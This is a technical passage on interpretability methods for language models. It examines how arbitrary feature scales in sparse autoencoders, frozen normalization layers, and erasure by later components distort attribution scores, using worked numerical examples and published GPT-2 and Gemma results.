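Rescaling a source doesn't change its write, so it doesn't change anything computed from the write, including the write norm, the local share, the projection share and the direct contribution to any target. The direct contribution is $a_s\,d_s^{\top} J\,e_t$, where a factor of $c$ in $a_s$ cancels a factor of $1/c$ in $d_s$. T's encoder vector has length 100 and the stream has length 250, so each of the three versions of B contributes $30 \times 0.1 \times 100/250 = 1.2$ to T, and A contributes $10 \times 0.5 \times 100/250 = 2$.

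This holds only when the activation and the decoder vector are multiplied together. Without the activation, rescaling the source by a factor of $c$ divides the weight $d_s^{\top} J\,e_t$ by $c$, and rescaling the target by $c$ multiplies it by $c$. A list of the strongest weights between features therefore depends on two arbitrary scales.

Incoming contributions depend on the target's scale. Suppose we triple T's encoder vector and bias, and its threshold if it has one, and divide its decoder vector by 3. T still does the same thing in the model, but everything it receives is three times as large:

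| Direct contribution to T | Original encoder | Tripled encoder |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| From B | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The ratio between the two rows is 5 to 3 in both columns, so we can still say that A contributes more to T than B does. Now suppose that B contributes 3 to a second target, U, also in layer 22. B's contribution to U is larger than A's contribution to T with the original encoder, but half as large with the tripled encoder. Raw edges into different targets are therefore not comparable, even on the same prompt and in the same layer.

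The scale of logits isn't arbitrary, because tripling all the logit directions would change the model's predictions. Feature A's direct contribution of 0.25 to the output logit and feature B's of 3 are therefore in a unit set by the language model itself.

When a feature is the target, its arbitrary scale factor cancels in any ratio of two quantities that both scale with its encoder. One can divide a contribution score by the sum of the target's inputs, or by the target's root-mean-square activation over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues use this kind of ratio to test their graphs, dividing the change in a target's activation by its activation before the intervention.

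### Choosing a common scale

Each remedy below is a rule, applied to all features, for choosing $c$ or an equivalent divisor. To compare the remedies on A and B, suppose that A's highest activation over some large dataset is 12.5 and B's is 8, and that A's threshold is 5 and B's is 0.5. Suppose also that the stream norms of 50 and 200 are typical for layers 3 and 20.

| Measure of strength on this prompt | Feature A | Feature B |
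|---|---|---|
| Activation × decoder norm | 10 | 30 |
| Activation ÷ maximum activation | 80% | 25% |
| Activation ÷ threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Activation × decoder norm ÷ typical stream norm | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Rescaling A or B doesn't change any of these numbers, but A scores higher in two rows and B in the other two. Removing the arbitrary part of the scale still leaves a choice of unit, and each choice involves an assumption about what makes two features equally strong.

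### Decoder norms

The most common convention gives every decoder vector a length of 1. The activation then equals the write norm, so A's activation stays at 10 and B's becomes 30. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this convention. Its training procedure rescales the decoder vectors after every update and removes the part of each gradient that points along the decoder vector, since that part would only change the vector's length.

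An alternative is to let the decoder norms vary and multiply each activation by its decoder norm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a switch from the first method to the second. The change matters for training because of the sparsity penalty. A plain penalty adds up the activations, so without a constraint on the decoder, training could halve every activation, double every decoder vector and cut the penalty in half with no loss of accuracy. It could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero and no longer encouraged sparsity. The new loss weights each activation by its decoder norm:

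$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i\,\|d_i\|$$

Rescaling a feature doesn't change this penalty. The Anthropic researchers considered the penalty the most important of several changes to their training method. After training, they apply the rescaling symmetry with $c = \|d_i\|$ to give each feature a unit decoder norm, which simplifies their analysis code.

Sparse autoencoders are still trained both with and without constraints on their decoder norms. A comparison Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread left the norms unconstrained for Gated autoencoders but not for TopK autoencoders. The baseline autoencoders in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) start with decoder norms of 0.1 and rescale their activations by the decoder norm. Comparing raw activations from two releases therefore requires first checking which convention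 each one follows.

Unit decoder norms also fix the scale on the target side, because setting the decoder's length determines the encoder's. Suppose T's decoder vector has length 3. Rescaling it to unit length triples T's encoder vector and raises A's contribution to T from 2 to 6, as in the right-hand column above. This means that if A's write disappeared and T stayed on, T's own write would be 6 units shorter. We can then measure contributions to T and U in the same unit, the length of the target's write.

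This convention works well enough within a layer, but it measures writes by their length in the raw residual stream. If the stream's norm grows fourfold between layers 3 and 20, a write of the same length is a quarter as large relative to the stream at layer 20 as at layer 3. The convention also assumes that longer writes have stronger effects, which is false for a write in a direction that no later component reads.

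For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end into one long vector, and use the norm of that vector in their penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(k\,\|d_i^{\text{all}}\|\,a_i\big), \qquad \|d_i^{\text{all}}\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\|^2}$$

Here $k$ is a constant that sets how soon the penalty levels off. This joint norm passes the rescaling test, but it can differ from the length of what the feature adds to the stream. If a feature writes to two layers with decoder norms of 3 and 4, the joint norm is 5, but the sum of the two vectors can have any length from 1 to 7, depending on the angle between them. The layers with the longest decoder vectors also mostly determine the joint norm. If the decoder norms are 1 in an early layer and 10 in a late one, the joint norm is 10.05, and removing the early write would only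 lower it to 10.

### Maximum activation

Dividing a feature's activation by its highest observed activation also gives a value that rescaling doesn't change, since both numbers scale by $c$. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* to compare features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. To measure how often two features are on at the same token, they counted a feature as on if its activation was at least 20% of its maximum over 17.5 million tokens. They used a relative cutoff because maximum activations vary widely, and some features might never reach a fixed cutoff that others almost always exceed.

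The method is reasonable for a yes-or-no question like theirs, but using it to measure strength assumes that all features are equally strong at their peaks. If the longest vector one feature writes has length 1 and the longest another writes has length 100, both score 100% at their maximum, so the correction removes a real difference along with the arbitrary one. In the example, B writes a vector three times as long as A's but scores 25% against A's 80%, because B is further below its own maximum on this prompt.

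The maximum also depends on a single token. If one odd token in the dataset raised A's maximum activation from 12.5 to 60, A's score on our prompt would fall from 80% to 17%, and A would count as off under the 20% rule even though the prompt hadn't changed. The unusually long stream at the first token is a likely source of such outliers. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text when they train their autoencoders, and it would be sensible to exclude them when computing the maximum too.

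More data can raise a feature's maximum activation but never lower it, and the size of the increase varies between features. In 17.5 million tokens, a feature that is active on one token in a hundred has 175,000 chances to reach a high value, while one that is active on one token in a million has about 17. The rare feature's maximum is probably an underestimate, which makes its relative activations look too high. The maximum also depends on the choice of text. For example, a feature for computer code may have a low maximum on a collection of novels. A high percentile of the non-zero activations would be less sensitive to outliers, but it would still depend on the dataset.

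Balcells and colleagues also computed the Pearson correlation between features' activations, which needs no correction for scale because it stays the same when either activation is multiplied by a positive constant. They found, for example, a chain of features for panic and fear running from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbours. A high correlation suggests that two features detect much the same thing, but it doesn't show which one matters more. When they switched features off to test for causal effects, correlation was only weakly related to the size of the effect.

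### Thresholds

A JumpReLU feature has a built-in reference point, the threshold at which it switches on. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, use it to set the scale. Their method, called parameter folding, is the rescaling symmetry with $c = 1/\theta$:

$$e' = \frac{e}{\theta}, \qquad b' = \frac{b}{\theta}, \qquad d' = \theta\,d, \qquad \theta' = 1$$

Dividing a feature's activation by its threshold $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder vector by $\theta$ makes every feature switch on at 1, so an activation of 4 means four times the threshold. If the decoder vector had unit length before, its new length is $\theta$, the length of the shortest vector the feature can write when active. The method needs no data, because the threshold is a parameter of the autoencoder, but it can't work for an ordinary ReLU feature, whose threshold is zero. The threshold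 also serves as a unit for incoming contributions. If T's threshold is 4, a contribution of 2 from A is half a threshold, and tripling T's encoder and threshold together doesn't change that fraction.

Balagansky and colleagues wanted to match features that have the same meaning in different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders, whose decoder vectors have unit length in every layer. The vectors' lengths therefore don't reflect the growth of the residual stream's norm with depth, but the average threshold rises roughly as that norm does. For each pair of layers, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the paired features' weights.

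Matching features with folded weights gave a lower squared error than matching with unfolded ones. This is weak evidence for folding, because Balagansky and colleagues measured the error on folded weights in both cases, which is the quantity folded matching is designed to minimise. Two other tests give better evidence. A language model compared text descriptions of the matched features, in about 1,600 judgements, and rated more pairs as similar when the matching used folded weights. Features matched this way were also more likely to be active together. The paper reports the results as plots, which show an improvement but give no single figure for its size.

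Even with folding, almost no feature pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to differences in sparsity between the autoencoders. For example, the autoencoders for layers 2 and 3 average 141 and 59 active features per token. When they chose autoencoders with more similar sparsity, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's stream better. Rescaling can't remove a difference in sparsity because it isn't a difference in scale.

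It is less clear why folding helps. For two features with unit decoder vectors, thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and an angle $\phi$ between the vectors, the squared difference after folding is

$$\|\theta_1 d_1 - \theta_2 d_2\|^2 = \theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 2\,\theta_1\theta_2\cos\phi$$

The first two terms add up to the same total for every complete pairing, so the method looks for the pairing with the highest sum of $\theta_1\theta_2\cos\phi$. Doubling all the thresholds in the later layer would double every term in that sum and leave the best pairing unchanged. The overall growth of the stream, which motivated the method, therefore can't affect the matching of decoder vectors.

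Two other explanations are possible. First, thresholds also differ between features in the same layer, so folding gives more weight to pairs with high thresholds. Second, folding divides the encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplies the decoder weights by it, so the decoder dominates the match when thresholds are above 1. That may well help, because Balagansky and colleagues found that matching on encoders alone worked poorly, while matching on decoders alone worked about as well as using both.

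### Standardizing each layer's activations

The remedies so far adjust one feature at a time. Many training methods also rescale an autoencoder's whole input, which changes the unit of every write norm in that layer.

Lieberum and colleagues divide the activation vectors at each layer and site by a constant $C$, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1. The raw norms vary by orders of magnitude between sites, so without this step the same training settings would have different effects at each one. If the stream's norm is four times as large in layer 20 as in layer 3, the squared error is 16 times as large for the same relative error, but a penalty on the sum of activations is only four times as large. A penalty that counts active features, like Gemma Scope's, doesn't grow. With the same $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty would therefore have less influence in layer 20, and the autoencoder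 there would probably end up with more active features. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* identifies this inconsistency between layers as a flaw in the original training method, and reports that normalizing the inputs greatly weakened the correlation between the stream's norm and the norm of the feature activations.

After training, Lieberum and colleagues fold the constant back in, so that the released autoencoder accepts the raw stream. The encoder and decoder vectors stay as they are, and the other parameters change as follows:

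$$\theta' = C\theta, \qquad b'_{\mathrm{dec}} = C\,b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = C\,b_{\mathrm{enc}} - C\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The last term accounts for the training version subtracting the decoder bias from its input, which the released version doesn't do. Every released activation is $C$ times as large as in training. Since the decoder vectors have unit length, each released activation is the feature's write norm in the model's own units.

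Features A and B, with constants of 50 and 200, have write norms of 0.20 and 0.15 in training units. Folding the constants back in gives 10 and 30. Both versions of each autoencoder are correct, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. A write norm in training units is in effect a local share, except that it is divided by the layer's typical stream norm instead of the norm at this token. The difference is usually small, except at the first token.

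Anthropic instead scales the data so that the average norm is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the vector. For a stream with 768 entries, A's and B's write norms would be about 5.5 and 4.2. Their ratio is the same as in Gemma Scope's training units, but the numbers are almost 28 times as large. The conversion that Anthropic applies after training changes the decoder norms but doesn't undo this scaling. Before using such an autoencoder, it's worth checking which input it expects, for instance by reconstructing a few raw vectors and seeing whether the error is unusually large.

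*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses the same scaling and also folds it back. The collection includes cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders. Each of its crosscoder features reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the stream itself at that layer and later ones. For both kinds, McDougall and colleagues standardize each layer separately, so a single feature has decoder vectors in several different units.

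Suppose a crosscoder feature has write norms of 0.6 in layer 3 and 0.8 in layer 20, both in standardized units. The joint norm is 1, and layer 20 accounts for 64% of its square. If the standardization constants are 50 for layer 3 and 200 for layer 20, the raw write norms are 30 and 160, and layer 20 accounts for 97%. The choice of units therefore affects whether the feature appears to belong to both layers or mainly to layer 20. Standardized units seem better for judging where a feature is prominent, because they measure each write relative to the residual stream at that layer. Raw units are needed for computing contributions, which depend on the vectors that the model adds and reads.

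The first *Gemma Scope* standardizes activations differently for its transcoders. They read the MLP's input after RMSNorm, where every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. Lieberum and colleagues divide both this input and the MLP output that the transcoder has to predict by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 48 in every layer of Gemma 2 2B because its stream has 2,304 entries. If A and B were features of such transcoders, their write norms would be about 0.21 and 0.63 in training units, so B's would still be three times A's. The transcoders' training units therefore keep the growth in write norms between layers, which the autoencoders' training units remove.

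## What does freezing the normalization layers do to a contribution?

Whichever convention sets a feature's scale, its write passes through a normalization layer before any later feature reads it. Frozen normalization divides A's write from layer 3 and B's write from layer 20 by the same constant before they reach the target T. This puts both writes in the same unit for T, but it ignores that each write helped determine the constant.

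### One divisor for both features

For contributions to T, the divisor is the stream's length in layer 22, which is 250. For the logit, it is the final length, 400. The example's four contributions are then:

| Direct contribution, frozen normalization | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| To feature T | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| To the output logit | 0.25 | 3.0 |

This calculation doesn't use the lengths of the stream in layers 3 and 20, where A and B write. Unlike the local share, frozen normalization divides both writes by the same number, so we can compare a layer-3 feature directly with a layer-20 feature, but only for one target at a time. A contributes more to T, while B contributes twelve times as much as A to the logit.

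A shared divisor doesn't affect the ranking for a single target, but it does affect comparisons between targets in different layers. Suppose another feature has the same encoder vector as T but reads the stream in layer 5, where the stream's length is about 60. A contributes 8.3 to that feature, about four times as much as to T. Without the divisor, both contributions would be 500 and would not reflect how much A's write is diluted between the two layers.

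A write that reaches T through an attention head is divided twice, once when the head reads the normalized stream at the source's position and again just before T. Two sources that take different routes can therefore have different overall divisors. All the divisors are constants on the given prompt, so the contributions still add up and are still in units of T's pre-activation.

### How researchers hold the denominator fixed

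Dunefsky and colleagues trace paths backward from a target. At each step, they multiply the vector that reads the stream by a "scaling constant" for that LayerNorm, which they describe as the norm of the vector before LayerNorm divided by its norm afterwards. That ratio seems to be upside down for a multiplier. In the example, the norm is 250 before and 1 after, so A's contribution to T would be 500 × 250 = 125,000 instead of 500 ÷ 250 = 2. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper's description should use the inverse.

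Ameisen and colleagues get the same result with a stop-gradient. The model runs forward as usual, and the backward pass, which computes derivatives, treats each denominator as a constant. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this to the RMSNorm layers of Llama 3.2 3B, and their output stays numerically identical to the original. This is true of any model, because fixing a number at its existing value doesn't change the forward pass. Freezing only affects predictions about what would happen if the stream were different.

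The usual method for logits is direct logit attribution. It divides the output of a component, such as an attention head, by the final denominator saved from the ordinary run, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The 0.25 and 3.0 in the table are direct logit attribution scores. For features that write once, with no attention heads in between, direct logit attribution equals the direct contribution to the logit.

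### What a frozen score leaves out

To see what the denominator does when it is free to change, take the derivative of the normalized stream with respect to the stream. If normalization only divides by the length, as in the example, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\frac{r}{\|r\|} \;=\; \frac{1}{\|r\|}\left(I - \frac{r\,r^{\top}}{\|r\|^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a change that is parallel to the stream, because a parallel write only makes the stream longer and normalization divides the extra length away. Frozen normalization keeps the factor $1/\|r\|$ but replaces the bracket with $I$, so it gives a parallel write full credit. Suppose the logit is 10, the final stream has length 400, and a write of length 40 points in the same direction as the stream. The write's frozen score is 1.0, a tenth of the logit, but removing the write would not change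 any logit.

The omitted part has a simple form. Let $u$ be the vector that reads the stream (T's encoder vector or a logit direction) and let $z = u\cdot r/\|r\|$ be what the target receives in total, before any bias. Multiplying the derivative by a write $w$ gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{u\cdot w}{\|r\|}}_{\text{frozen score}} \;-\; \mu(w)\,z, \qquad \mu(w) = \frac{r\cdot w}{\|r\|^2}$$

Here $\mu(w)$ is the projection share that Mickus and colleagues used for BERT. A live normalization layer therefore subtracts from each write's contribution an amount proportional to the write's share of the stream's length and to the total that the target receives.

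This also shows why conservation requires freezing. Over a complete set of writes, the frozen scores add up to $z$ and the projection shares add up to 1, so the live scores add up to $z - z = 0$ for any model and prompt. More intuitively, the sum of the live scores of everything in the stream measures how the target would respond if the whole stream grew by the same percentage, and the target wouldn't respond. (Real normalization layers add a tiny constant inside the denominator, so the sum isn't quite zero.) If Ameisen and colleagues left out the stop-gradient on the denominators, the edges into a feature would cancel out instead of adding up to its pre-activation. Relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a conserved score backward through a network, often treats the denominator as a constant for the same reason.

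Suppose the perpendicular writes of length 3 and 4 form a stream of length 5, and a logit direction of length 10 points along the shorter write. The logit is then $3 \times 10/5 = 6$.

| | Write of length 3 | Write of length 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Live derivative × write | 3.84 | −3.84 | 0 |
| Change in the logit on removal | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The longer write is perpendicular to the logit direction, so its frozen score is zero. But removing it shortens the stream from 5 to 3 and raises the logit from 6 to 10. The longer write therefore lowers the logit by increasing the stream's length, which normalization divides by. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The frozen scores divide up the logit the model actually produced, the live scores describe the effect of a very small change to each write, and the last row shows the effect of removing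 a write entirely.

### Removing B exactly

In most cases a single feature is a much smaller part of the stream, and the three numbers are closer together. Suppose the logit is 10 and B's write has a cosine of 0.3 with the final stream (instead of the −0.1 assumed earlier for the projection shares). Before normalization, the dot product of the stream with the logit direction is $10 \times 400 = 4{,}000$, of which B supplies $30 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 1{,}200$. Removing B leaves 2,800. It also changes the length of the stream to

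$$\sqrt{400^2 - 2\cdot 400\cdot 30\cdot 0.3 + 30^2} \;=\; \sqrt{153{,}700} \;\approx\; 392.0$$

The new logit is $2{,}800/392.0 \approx 7.14$, so removing B lowers the logit by about 2.86. The frozen score of 3.0 is 5% too high, because it divides the remaining 2,800 by the old length of 400. The live derivative predicts a drop of 2.78, slightly too low. With the earlier cosine of −0.1, removing B would lengthen the stream and lower the logit by 3.07, so the frozen score would be too low.

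For a short write, the omitted part is the following fraction of the frozen score:

$$\frac{\cos(w,r)\,\cos(u,r)}{\cos(u,w)}$$

The fractional error doesn't depend on the length of the write. It is large when the write aligns closely with the stream, the stream aligns closely with the target direction, and the write aligns only weakly with the target direction. For B the fraction is $0.3 \times 0.1/0.4 = 7.5\%$. For A, which has a cosine of 0.2 with the final stream, it is $0.2 \times 0.1/0.1 = 20\%$, so removing A lowers the logit by 0.20 rather than the 0.25 calculated with frozen normalization. B still contributes more than A, but by a factor of 14 instead of 12.

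A small frozen score can even have the wrong sign. If A's cosine with the logit direction were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its frozen score would be +0.025, but removing A would raise the logit by about 0.022. The sign of a small frozen score is therefore unreliable, and a graph for one prompt can contain thousands of small edges.

Splitting a head or an MLP into features redistributes the error from freezing without removing it, even though each feature's write is short. The omitted terms $\mu(w)z$ are additive, so the features' terms sum to the term for the whole component. After the split, however, errors of opposite sign may fall on different features.

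When the target is a logit, there is little need to accept the error from freezing, because computing the exact effect of removing a write from the final stream requires only one extra vector length. However, the exact effects do not satisfy conservation, as the last row of the table for the two perpendicular writes shows.

### Measured errors in GPT-2

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of the final denominator on real text. Self-repair is a model's tendency to make up for part of what it loses when one of its components is switched off. Some self-repair happens because later components respond to the change, but some comes from the final LayerNorm alone. Removing a head's output shortens the residual stream vector, so the LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that is left. The paper found that, on the 2% of tokens where each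 head had the largest direct effect, this rescaling made up for around 30% of that effect, on average across many layers.

Self-repair was so noisy that the paper had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. This counts cases where LayerNorm made the loss worse as zero, which may have raised the average. Even so, 30% is much larger than the 5% correction for B in the invented example.

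In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and scored each head's effect on the logit of the correct next token. To get the exact effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, reapplied the final LayerNorm with a new denominator, and took the difference in the logit, as we just did for B. They then divided the average absolute error of direct logit attribution by the average absolute size of the exact effect.

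The normalized error was 49.07% (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%), so the frozen score was off by about half the size of a typical effect. This roughly agrees with the self-repair result. If rescaling offsets 30% of a frozen score, the true effect is 70% of that score, and the error is 0.3/0.7 = 43% of the true effect.

There are two reasons not to apply the 49% directly to features. Baroni and colleagues tested whole heads, so their experiment did not measure how the error is spread over a transcoder's features. They also scored single logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it changes $z$, and the omitted term is proportional to $z$. If the logits share a large offset, the error for a single logit could be large while the error for the difference between two logits is small. The difference is probably a better target, since the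 softmax depends only on differences.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more radical solution is to stop computing the denominators from the input. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced each denominator in GPT-2 small with an average measured over a few prompts. This is a stronger kind of freezing than the one used for attribution, because the average differs from the correct value at most tokens and so changes the forward pass. Replacing the denominators in every layer at once damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning could not recover it, but the method worked when he replaced them one layer at a time with some fine-tuning in between. For most of the process, the first token and the end-of-text token needed a separate constant because the residual stream has a much larger norm there.

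Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They first removed the LayerNorms in front of the MLPs, then those in front of the attention heads, and then the final LayerNorm. They added a penalty that encourages the final stream to have a similar size at every position, because an earlier version without it worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models. As a control, they fine-tuned ordinary copies of each model for the same number of steps.

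The table gives the average loss on text from The Pile, a large public dataset, after they filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
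| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the best version of each model. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 in GPT-2 small corresponds to having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

The XL model has a serious weakness that the table doesn't show. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile is 130, although its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The model makes extremely confident wrong predictions on a very small number of sequences. Perhaps the norm of the residual stream becomes unusually large on those sequences and the fixed divisor can't adjust for it.

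In the LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 small, the error of direct logit attribution was 0.00%. It had to be zero, because the two formulas are identical when the denominator is constant. In the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, the error was still 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't reduce it.

Heimersheim took his model's good performance as evidence that freezing the denominators probably doesn't hide much important behaviour. But a model may have used LayerNorm before it learned to do without it, which weakens this evidence. Baroni and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 medium. Its last MLP contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large weights and affect all the logits about equally. These neurons lengthen the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less sure of its prediction.

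When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons with their averages, the loss of the original GPT-2 medium went up. In the version without LayerNorm, this had no effect. The neurons had worked entirely through the denominator, so a frozen score would have missed their effect. The version without LayerNorm was also more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed.

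A late feature could do the same thing. Suppose it writes a vector of length 200, perpendicular to the rest of the final stream and to every logit direction. Its frozen scores would all be zero, but removing it would shorten the stream from 400 to 346 and make every logit grow by 15%.

### Attribution patching

Removing LayerNorm made no difference to attribution patching, another common method. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal activations with those from another prompt, and records how the output changes. Activation patching requires a separate run for every replacement. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activations by the derivative of the output, without freezing the normalization layers.

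Many researchers expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in these estimates. If a patch changes the residual stream mostly along the stream's own direction, the derivative through the next LayerNorm is close to zero, even when the change is large enough to matter. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They patched the stream before each layer and compared the estimates with the true effects.

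The estimates were no better without LayerNorm. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so if anything they got slightly worse. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the model's other nonlinearities, which would be those in the attention heads and MLPs.

This fits with the 49% error for direct logit attribution. On the direct route from a write to a logit, the final normalization is the only nonlinear step, so it causes all of the error. Attribution patching covers every route through the rest of the model, where many other steps are nonlinear. For a feature like B, with only a few layers after it, the normalization error is therefore likely to matter a good deal. For A, most of the uncertainty about its total effect probably comes from the MLPs and attention patterns in between. (Frozen denominators can also give a replacement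 model the wrong response to a perturbation, but that is a separate problem.)

### Larger models with RMSNorm

All these measurements are from small, old models. Baroni and colleagues left newer ones to future work, and their comparison of frozen and exact scores covers only GPT-2 small. Most current open models use RMSNorm and are much larger.

The same algebra applies to an RMSNorm model, since the division works the same way in both kinds of layer. The live scores still add up to zero, and a write parallel to the stream still has no effect. The size of the error may differ because it depends on the three cosines above, which can vary between models but would be easy to measure.

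We can guess the direction in which some models would differ. In a model with massive activations, an ordinary feature that doesn't write to the few dominant entries would have a cosine near zero with the stream, so freezing would be almost exact for it. A feature that does write to them would mainly affect the denominator, so its frozen scores would be badly wrong.

Freezing is likely to cause a further error in Gemma 2 and other peri-norm models, because the denominator of their output normalization depends on the sublayer's whole output. A feature usually makes up a much larger part of its own sublayer's output than of the whole stream, so it has more influence on this denominator than on the one in front of T. If a transcoder predicts the MLP's output before this normalization, freezing the normalization could cause a larger error than freezing the others.

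### Writes that later layers erase

A direct score can mislead even when the denominator is exact, because a later component may add a vector that cancels the write before the target reads the stream.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured how much of each component's output $w$ was still present at later points in the residual stream $r$ of GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They used the ratio $r\cdot w/\|w\|^2$, which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. The projection share instead divides by the squared length of the stream.

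For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, whose attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head and together cancelled about 91% of its output. To check that the six heads were responding to this output, Janiak and colleagues hid it from the part of each head that determines what the head writes. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

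Direct logit attribution is misleading when later heads erase what an earlier head wrote. It attributes an effect to the first head even though most of that head's output has been removed, and an equally spurious opposite effect to the six later heads. Across many predictions, the two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

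Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to exploit this. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution indicates that the first head raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its score hardly changed, because the head wrote much the same vector, pointing towards "bottom", whatever the prompt. Other heads with high scores on these prompts lost those scores when their inputs changed. The experiment covers one head in one small model, so it isn't clear how common erasure is. However, the negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B suggest that something similar happens in larger models.

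Erasure matters for comparisons between layers because more later layers can erase an early write. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 reads A's write and adds −0.9 times the same vector. A's direct logit attribution score is still 0.25, but only 0.025 reaches the logit. Far fewer layers could erase B's write, which enters in layer 20.

The direct contribution in an attribution graph handles this case better. Its matrix $J$ includes routes through attention heads, so the head's −0.225 counts towards A, and A's direct contribution to the logit is the correct 0.025. But $J$ doesn't include routes through MLPs. If an MLP feature did the erasing instead, A would keep its direct contribution of 0.25, and the negative amount would count towards the MLP feature. One would have to follow the path from A through that feature to see that the two cancel.

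Direct scores can also be too low for early components. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where GPT-2 small has to complete the second year with a number above 32. They replaced an MLP's output with its output for a start year ending in 01, either only on its direct path to the logits or only on its paths through later MLPs, and measured how much the model's performance fell:

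| | Direct path only | Paths through later MLPs only |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

The direct effect of MLP 10 is four times that of MLP 8. When Hanna and colleagues included the indirect paths, the two were much closer. Adding both columns gives a rough total of 72% for MLP 10 and 53% for MLP 8. These MLPs are only two layers apart, while A and B are seventeen apart.

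## What happens when each feature's inputs are scaled to sum to one?

Like MLP 8 in the greater-than task, feature A acts partly through later components. It contributes 0.25 directly to the output logit and 2.0 to T, which then raises the logit. The two numbers are in different units, so we can't combine them as they are. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by converting every contribution into a share of what its target receives. They build a score from these shares and call it influence.

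### From contributions to influence

The calculation starts from the attribution graph for one prompt, with a direct contribution $A_{s\to t}$ on every edge. It replaces each contribution by its absolute value and divides by the sum of everything that enters the same target:

$$P_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The inputs of every target now add up to 1, and $P_{ts}$ is the share that comes from source $s$. If A supplies a quarter of T's input and T supplies half of the logit's, then A supplies an eighth of the logit's input through T. The influence of one node on another is the sum of such products over all the paths between them. The matrix $P^2$ holds the sums for two-step paths, $P^3$ those for three-step paths, and so on, so the total is

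$$M = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

(The paper uses the letters $A$ and $B$ for these two matrices, which would clash with the names of the example's features.)

A single matrix inversion therefore covers every path. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model knows, uses the same formula but requires the matrix to have a norm below 1. For an attribution graph, the formula works whatever the norm, because the graph has no loops and the powers of $P$ are zero beyond the length of the longest path.

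The graph usually contains logits for several possible next tokens. The last step is to compute a node's score by averaging its influence on these logits, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

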